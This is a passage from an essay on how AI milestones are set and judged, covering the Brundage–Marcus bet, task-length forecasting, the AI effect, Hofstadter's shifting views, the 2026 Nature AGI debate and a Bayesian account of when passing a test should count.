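A task counts if a system could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has built one. The bet's suggested limit is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. By comparison, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The rule is sensible because companies have little reason to automate some tasks, such as writing obituaries, but it means the judges must estimate what somebody could have built.

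They may also need to decide how strict to be. An agreed clarification of the last task suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to formalise all 20. A system that succeeds with 97% of papers would pass only about 54% of the time.

Brundage can fail two tasks and still win. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he needs all of the other eight, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. If each of those three tasks has a 50% chance of success and each of the other seven has a 95% chance, all independent, his chance of winning is about 74%. At odds of ten to one, he should expect to make money only if that chance is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

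Other forecasters thought Brundage overconfident from the start. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. Forecasters on a related question gave a 99% chance that AI would read novels reliably before 2030, so the low odds did not reflect scepticism about AI in general. The odds predate the mathematical results of 2026, but those results mainly help with a task he was already likely to win. The bet's terms include a request that readers not infer Marcus's own odds from the ten-to-one stakes.

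### Task length and economic output

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that a milestone should be unambiguous, indicate real effects on the economy and society, directly measure what is of interest, and leave no room for degenerate solutions. It gives the bar examination as an example of an indirect measure. Credentials are clear milestones, but they tend to be indirect.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This measure is useful for forecasting because it moves continuously. If a model's limit is one hour and doubles every six months, it reaches a 40-hour working week after log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings, or about two years and eight months. If the limit doubles every four months,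 it takes about one year and nine months. A forecaster can tell within half a year which rate is closer, whereas someone who predicts a Nobel Prize may wait decades for any evidence of whether the forecast is right.

Even within one subject, how AI compares with human experts can depend on the length of the task, which a single examination mark would not show. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that on RE-Bench, a set of problems in AI research engineering, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

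However, task length doesn't put all tasks on one scale either. The *TuringSpace* puzzles take people half a minute and Astra fails a quarter of them, while mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. A trend in software tasks is probably a better guide than a medal or a degree to what agents will soon be able to do in software, but it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to fold laundry.

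Tests of economic output, such as Nilsson's fraction of jobs or Suleyman's $1 million, are the most direct, but they respond slowly. A firm has to buy the system, reorganise around it and find out whether customers are satisfied. Even then, a change in output may reflect interest rates or a new manager. These tests suit a government that wants to know how many jobs have changed, but they give it little warning.

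Nobody appears to have compared how well credentials, task lengths and economic measures predict the same later events. Until someone does, the main argument for using task length is that it quickly reveals when a forecast is wrong.

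## Whether the standard changes once a machine meets it

A forecast can come true without settling an argument, because people may decide afterwards that the event never mattered. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine does it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put the idea into one sentence in about 1970. His *CV* gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though people usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. He had in mind people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so have to call an ability something other than intelligence if a machine or an animal has it.

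The best-known description of this habit of changing the standard, which writers usually credit to the historian of AI Pamela McCorduck, appears in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016). According to that description, whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking". In an essay for the website Edge, McCorduck wrote that the definition of thinking is social rather than scientific. She added that machines don't yet think like Einstein, but neither do most people, and nobody questions whether those people are human.

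### Hofstadter changes his mind twice

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and moods. If asked to play, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. Davis argued in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's prediction had already failed, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone with astonishingly little knowledge of chess. It couldn't define checkmate or work out that a bishop on a black square can never reach a white one, because bishops move diagonally. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper,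 since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. That skill was not enough to win the rematch in May 1997, which Deep Blue won.

Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess before the rematch. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, in a report that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He believed that a program could play chess without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He said music and literature were different because they required a soul.

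Experts disagreed about what Deep Blue had shown. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, said Deep Blue was thinking, though he admitted that brute force had mattered more than he expected. The philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence required consciousness. After the rematch, McDermott (1997) noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were rushing to say the machine was not actually intelligent. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players.

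Hofstadter's earlier views seem to be a clear example of the AI effect, but he later revised them in the opposite direction. After the release of GPT-4, he said in Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* that he had to start assigning meaning to what language models wrote. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, and that ideas implied thinking and some degree of consciousness.

Hofstadter reached this conclusion with a criterion from his 1979 book, that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. A program he wrote in the 1960s failed this criterion because it filled grammatical sentences with random words. Language models increasingly met it, despite blunders such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails when *n* is 1. Hofstadter found the conclusion terrifying but accepted it, which suggests that he had not given up chess as a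 standard merely to protect human dignity.

### Dropping a test, raising the bar, redefining the word

People who complain about moving goalposts often run together three changes that need different justifications.

Hofstadter stopped treating mastery of chess as a sign of thought. Dropping a test like this is reasonable if someone has found a way to pass it without the ability it was meant to detect.

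Researchers raise the standard when they write a harder test of the same ability, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) did with Humanity's Last Exam. This doesn't require anyone to withdraw credit for scores on the older tests.

However, people who raise the standard can end up looking for anything a model gets wrong. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* recounts that GPT-2 failed many of Gary Marcus's questions, and that GPT-3 did significantly better but failed some different questions he found. Such failures are useful to engineers, but a persistent critic can find some in almost any system. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, someone who tries 200 has about an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. The failure rate on questions chosen beforehand is better evidence than failures found this way.

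Tesler complained that people redefine "intelligence" to exclude what a machine has achieved. Labels in this field can also widen. *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that people did not call neural networks "AI" in the 1990s, and that the label has since spread for marketing reasons.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the popular version of the charge. It cites a friend of the writer, who said that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's systems humanlike or even superhuman if they could have seen them. That is probably true, but those people would have been judging before anyone had spent years finding out where such systems fail, so their verdict should not bind people who know more.

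### The charge of a double standard

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. It asked whether AI already had human-level intelligence, and they answered that it did. According to Johnson, writing for their university, they began by listing what general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, cover every task, work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. They then set out a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence:

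1. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins olympiad gold, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, as very few people do.

Chen and his colleagues said that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They didn't think any single test was decisive. But people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they usually have much less evidence.

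This comparison makes the charge of bad faith more convincing. Critics point out that models invent facts, but people also confidently assert false memories. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a year. Models have no bodies, but people would credit an alien with intelligence even if they knew it only by radio. Chen and his colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias" that critics seem to apply only to AI.

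Critics who add a requirement just after a machine has succeeded need to justify it if nobody would impose it on a human candidate. Belkin suggests they add it because the subject threatens people's belief in their own uniqueness. He may be right about many critics, but an objection made from a bad motive can still be correct.

### Published replies

Some readers thought the comment changed its own standard. It begins by defining a general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story, replying on Daily Nous, found it puzzling that the comment later dismisses tasks involving movement as a human peculiarity, since its definition was based on humans.

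In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus also argue that it is those claiming AGI has arrived who have weakened the standard. Researchers introduced the term, they say, for systems that cope flexibly with unfamiliar situations, and those claiming success now use it to mean high scores on benchmarks. They also argue that the same answers can come from very different processes. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident.

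They are right about the history. In a 2012 roadmap, for example, Adams and colleagues wanted machines to face settings that their developers could not know in advance. Some of their other evidence is weaker. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity depend on how quickly firms reorganise as well as on what models can do. They also played down models' mathematics as recombining known techniques to solve isolated problems, a description that was fairer before the proofs of autumn 2026.

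Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody has another explanation for intelligent human behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this mechanism explains what the models do. Establishing AGI would therefore require evidence of behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

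If an achievement doesn't count as intelligent once a mechanism explains it, it is hard to see how any machine could qualify, because whatever a machine does comes from its mechanism. The same rule would mean that people stopped being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "It predicts text" explains how a model found a proof about as well as "neurons fire" explains how Einstein found relativity. Second Thoughts describes the same step in what it calls the Great Cycle of AI Milestones. Once people understand how a program passed a test, they decide that the test never required intelligence.

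*Turing cycles* objects to the question instead, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and not in another. The uneven profile of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for GPT-5 supports this view. But it is also a safe view, because no result could prove it wrong.

### When a pass should count for less

Critics can defend dropping a test with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Call a system general if it has the wide ability that a test is supposed to detect, and narrow if it doesn't. Suppose that 10% of the systems that might take the test are general, and that a general system passes 90% of the time. If a narrow system passes with probability *q*, then

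P(general | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *q*).

The table shows what happens to 1,000 such systems.

| Chance that a narrow system passes (*q*) | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is general |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% |

Hofstadter's 1979 prediction implied that *q* was close to zero for chess. Deep Blue showed that it wasn't, so he was right to drop the test, regardless of how he felt about machines. By contrast, the people Tesler described start with a 0% chance that any machine is intelligent, so the formula gives 0% whatever the machine does.

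Anyone who knew how Deep Blue worked could see that its route was narrow, but researchers have to look for language models' narrow routes by experiment. Melanie Mitchell gives examples of narrow routes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. One neural network was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. In a 2025 study, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, and all the models they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is still 190, and a model that subtracts the five has probably learned a pattern in how such problems are worded.

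Newer models may not be misled by the irrelevant detail about the kiwis. Researchers should also give the altered problems to people, because such a detail can mislead a tired student too. Mitchell says that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted them.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses similar reasoning against the charge of a double standard in a reply on Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous table listing a good response to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. How a system produced its answers is therefore also evidence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look harder if she knows many people are making convincing imitations. In the formula, *q* is low for a person without a phone and higher for a machine,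 so a critic can apply one rule to both and reach different verdicts.

That answers the accusation of bias well. But Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without having to be larger than the visible universe, as the table would. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Chen and his colleagues could reply that they rely on many tests rather than one. Suppose that *q* is 50% for each of eight tests, and that passing one makes a system of either kind no more likely to pass the next. A system that passes all eight then has about a 92% chance of being general. If a system can pass all eight by a single narrow route, such as having absorbed most of what people have published, the chance stays at 17%. The strength of the cascade as evidence therefore depends on how different the tests are.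 Conversation, olympiad proofs and doctoral-level questions are fairly varied, but in all of them someone else gives the system the question.

### What critics should say in advance

A critic can abuse this defence by claiming after any pass that *q* must have been high all along. To use it fairly, she has to say in advance which harder test would count and why she expects no narrow route to it.

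When a machine passes, she can reasonably trust the test less, but she must also take the machine much more seriously. Suppose she thinks beforehand that *q* is probably 1%, but allows a 20% chance that it is really 50%. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the chance that the test was easy from 20% to 58%, even if nobody has found the trick, and the chance that the machine is general from 10% to 48%. A critic who insisted that only a general system could pass cannot revise his view of the test in this way, and has to show how a narrow system could have passed or concede that the machine is general.

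Few critics have met both conditions. In the 1996 newspaper report, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be after chess, and suggested the board game go, or completing a tax return without an audit. Within about twenty years AlphaGo, another narrow program, had beaten the world's best go players. Hofstadter did better by naming music and literature in advance, but his reason was that they require a soul, which nobody can test. Searle demanded consciousness but offered no test for it. Marcus has committed himself more clearly than most, because his bet with Miles Brundage specifies the tasks and the deadline.

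Enthusiasts owe something similar. Those who say that machines have reached human-level intelligence should name a result that would have shown otherwise.

### Milestones that hold still

Second Thoughts tried to write milestones that would escape the cycle, and found it surprisingly hard. One problem is that a degenerate solution can meet the wording of a milestone but not its purpose. A program called Racter "wrote" a book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, in 1984, but probably nobody would have published it if a person had written it. For scientific discoveries, Second Thoughts would exclude results that are publishable only because an AI produced them, flukes, and the work of specialised systems such as AlphaFold. It would also require several discoveries in different fields.

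Milestones based on real work have a different weakness, which Second Thoughts calls self-pollution. Suppose a software project has 1,000 open repair requests and a new model can complete 600 of them. Once the project's volunteers let it do so, only the 400 it can't do remain, and the share of open requests it can handle falls to zero. A better measure is the share of closed requests that AI completed without help, although this reflects all available tools combined rather than the ability of one model.

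The standard for a credential can also change once machines can meet it. The journal TMLR, for example, has good reason to demand more now that AI agents can produce routine papers. If it does, a paper accepted in 2027 will have met a higher standard than one accepted in 2025, so forecasters who use publication as a milestone should say which year's standard they mean.

The only two milestones that Second Thoughts found to meet all its criteria were excelling in the Putnam mathematics contest and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. DeepSeek has since reported a near-perfect Putnam score. Robots still fail most household tasks, and even one that succeeds at laundry may be able to do nothing else. Such a robot would still be useful for laundry, but its narrowness would matter a great deal to someone looking for general intelligence.

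Large sums can also depend on how AGI is defined. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies the claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Appointing judges beforehand is sensible, but the standard could still shift, because the work that people are paid to do will change as machines take over parts of it.

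Taken together, these cases suggest some rules for anyone setting a milestone:

1. Fix the test, including its date, its pass mark and the source of fresh questions.
2. Fix the help allowed, including money, time, number of attempts and human assistance.
3. Choose judges who have no stake in the result.
4. Say what a pass would show, such as that a product is useful or that a system has general ability.
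5. If the claim is about general ability, have each side write down how likely a narrow system is to pass, and why.

The fifth rule commits people the most. A sceptic who accepts the example's 10% and 90% and sets *q* at 5% has agreed in advance that a machine that passes has a 67% chance of being general.

### Proofs that people do not yet understand

After the proofs of 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute and several mathematicians said they still wanted human understanding. An AI enthusiast may think they are changing the standard again.

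Mathematicians wanted proofs to provide understanding long before language models existed. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they had a computer check far more cases than a person could, and many colleagues complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem was true. According to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter similarly saw little point in mastering a task without gaining insight, and said that Deep Blue revealed nothing about how people play chess. In 2021 Kitano also asked that a machine scientist explain what it had found and why it mattered.

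Mathematicians have long considered whether people can follow a proof when deciding how much they value it or whether it deserves a prize. Requiring this before crediting a machine with mathematical ability would be new. None of the forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 is known to have added that people must be able to follow it.

The two uses are easy to confuse because, before computers could check proofs, mathematicians had to understand an argument to know it was correct. Lean can now verify a proof that nobody understands. A critic who thinks explaining a proof takes more ability than finding one can still propose explanation as a harder test, as long as she does so before a machine passes it. For example, a model could teach the Riemann proof to number theorists who had no part in it, and independent examiners could then ask them to apply its method to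 problems new to both them and the model. They would be unlikely to succeed if the model's explanation were fluent but empty.
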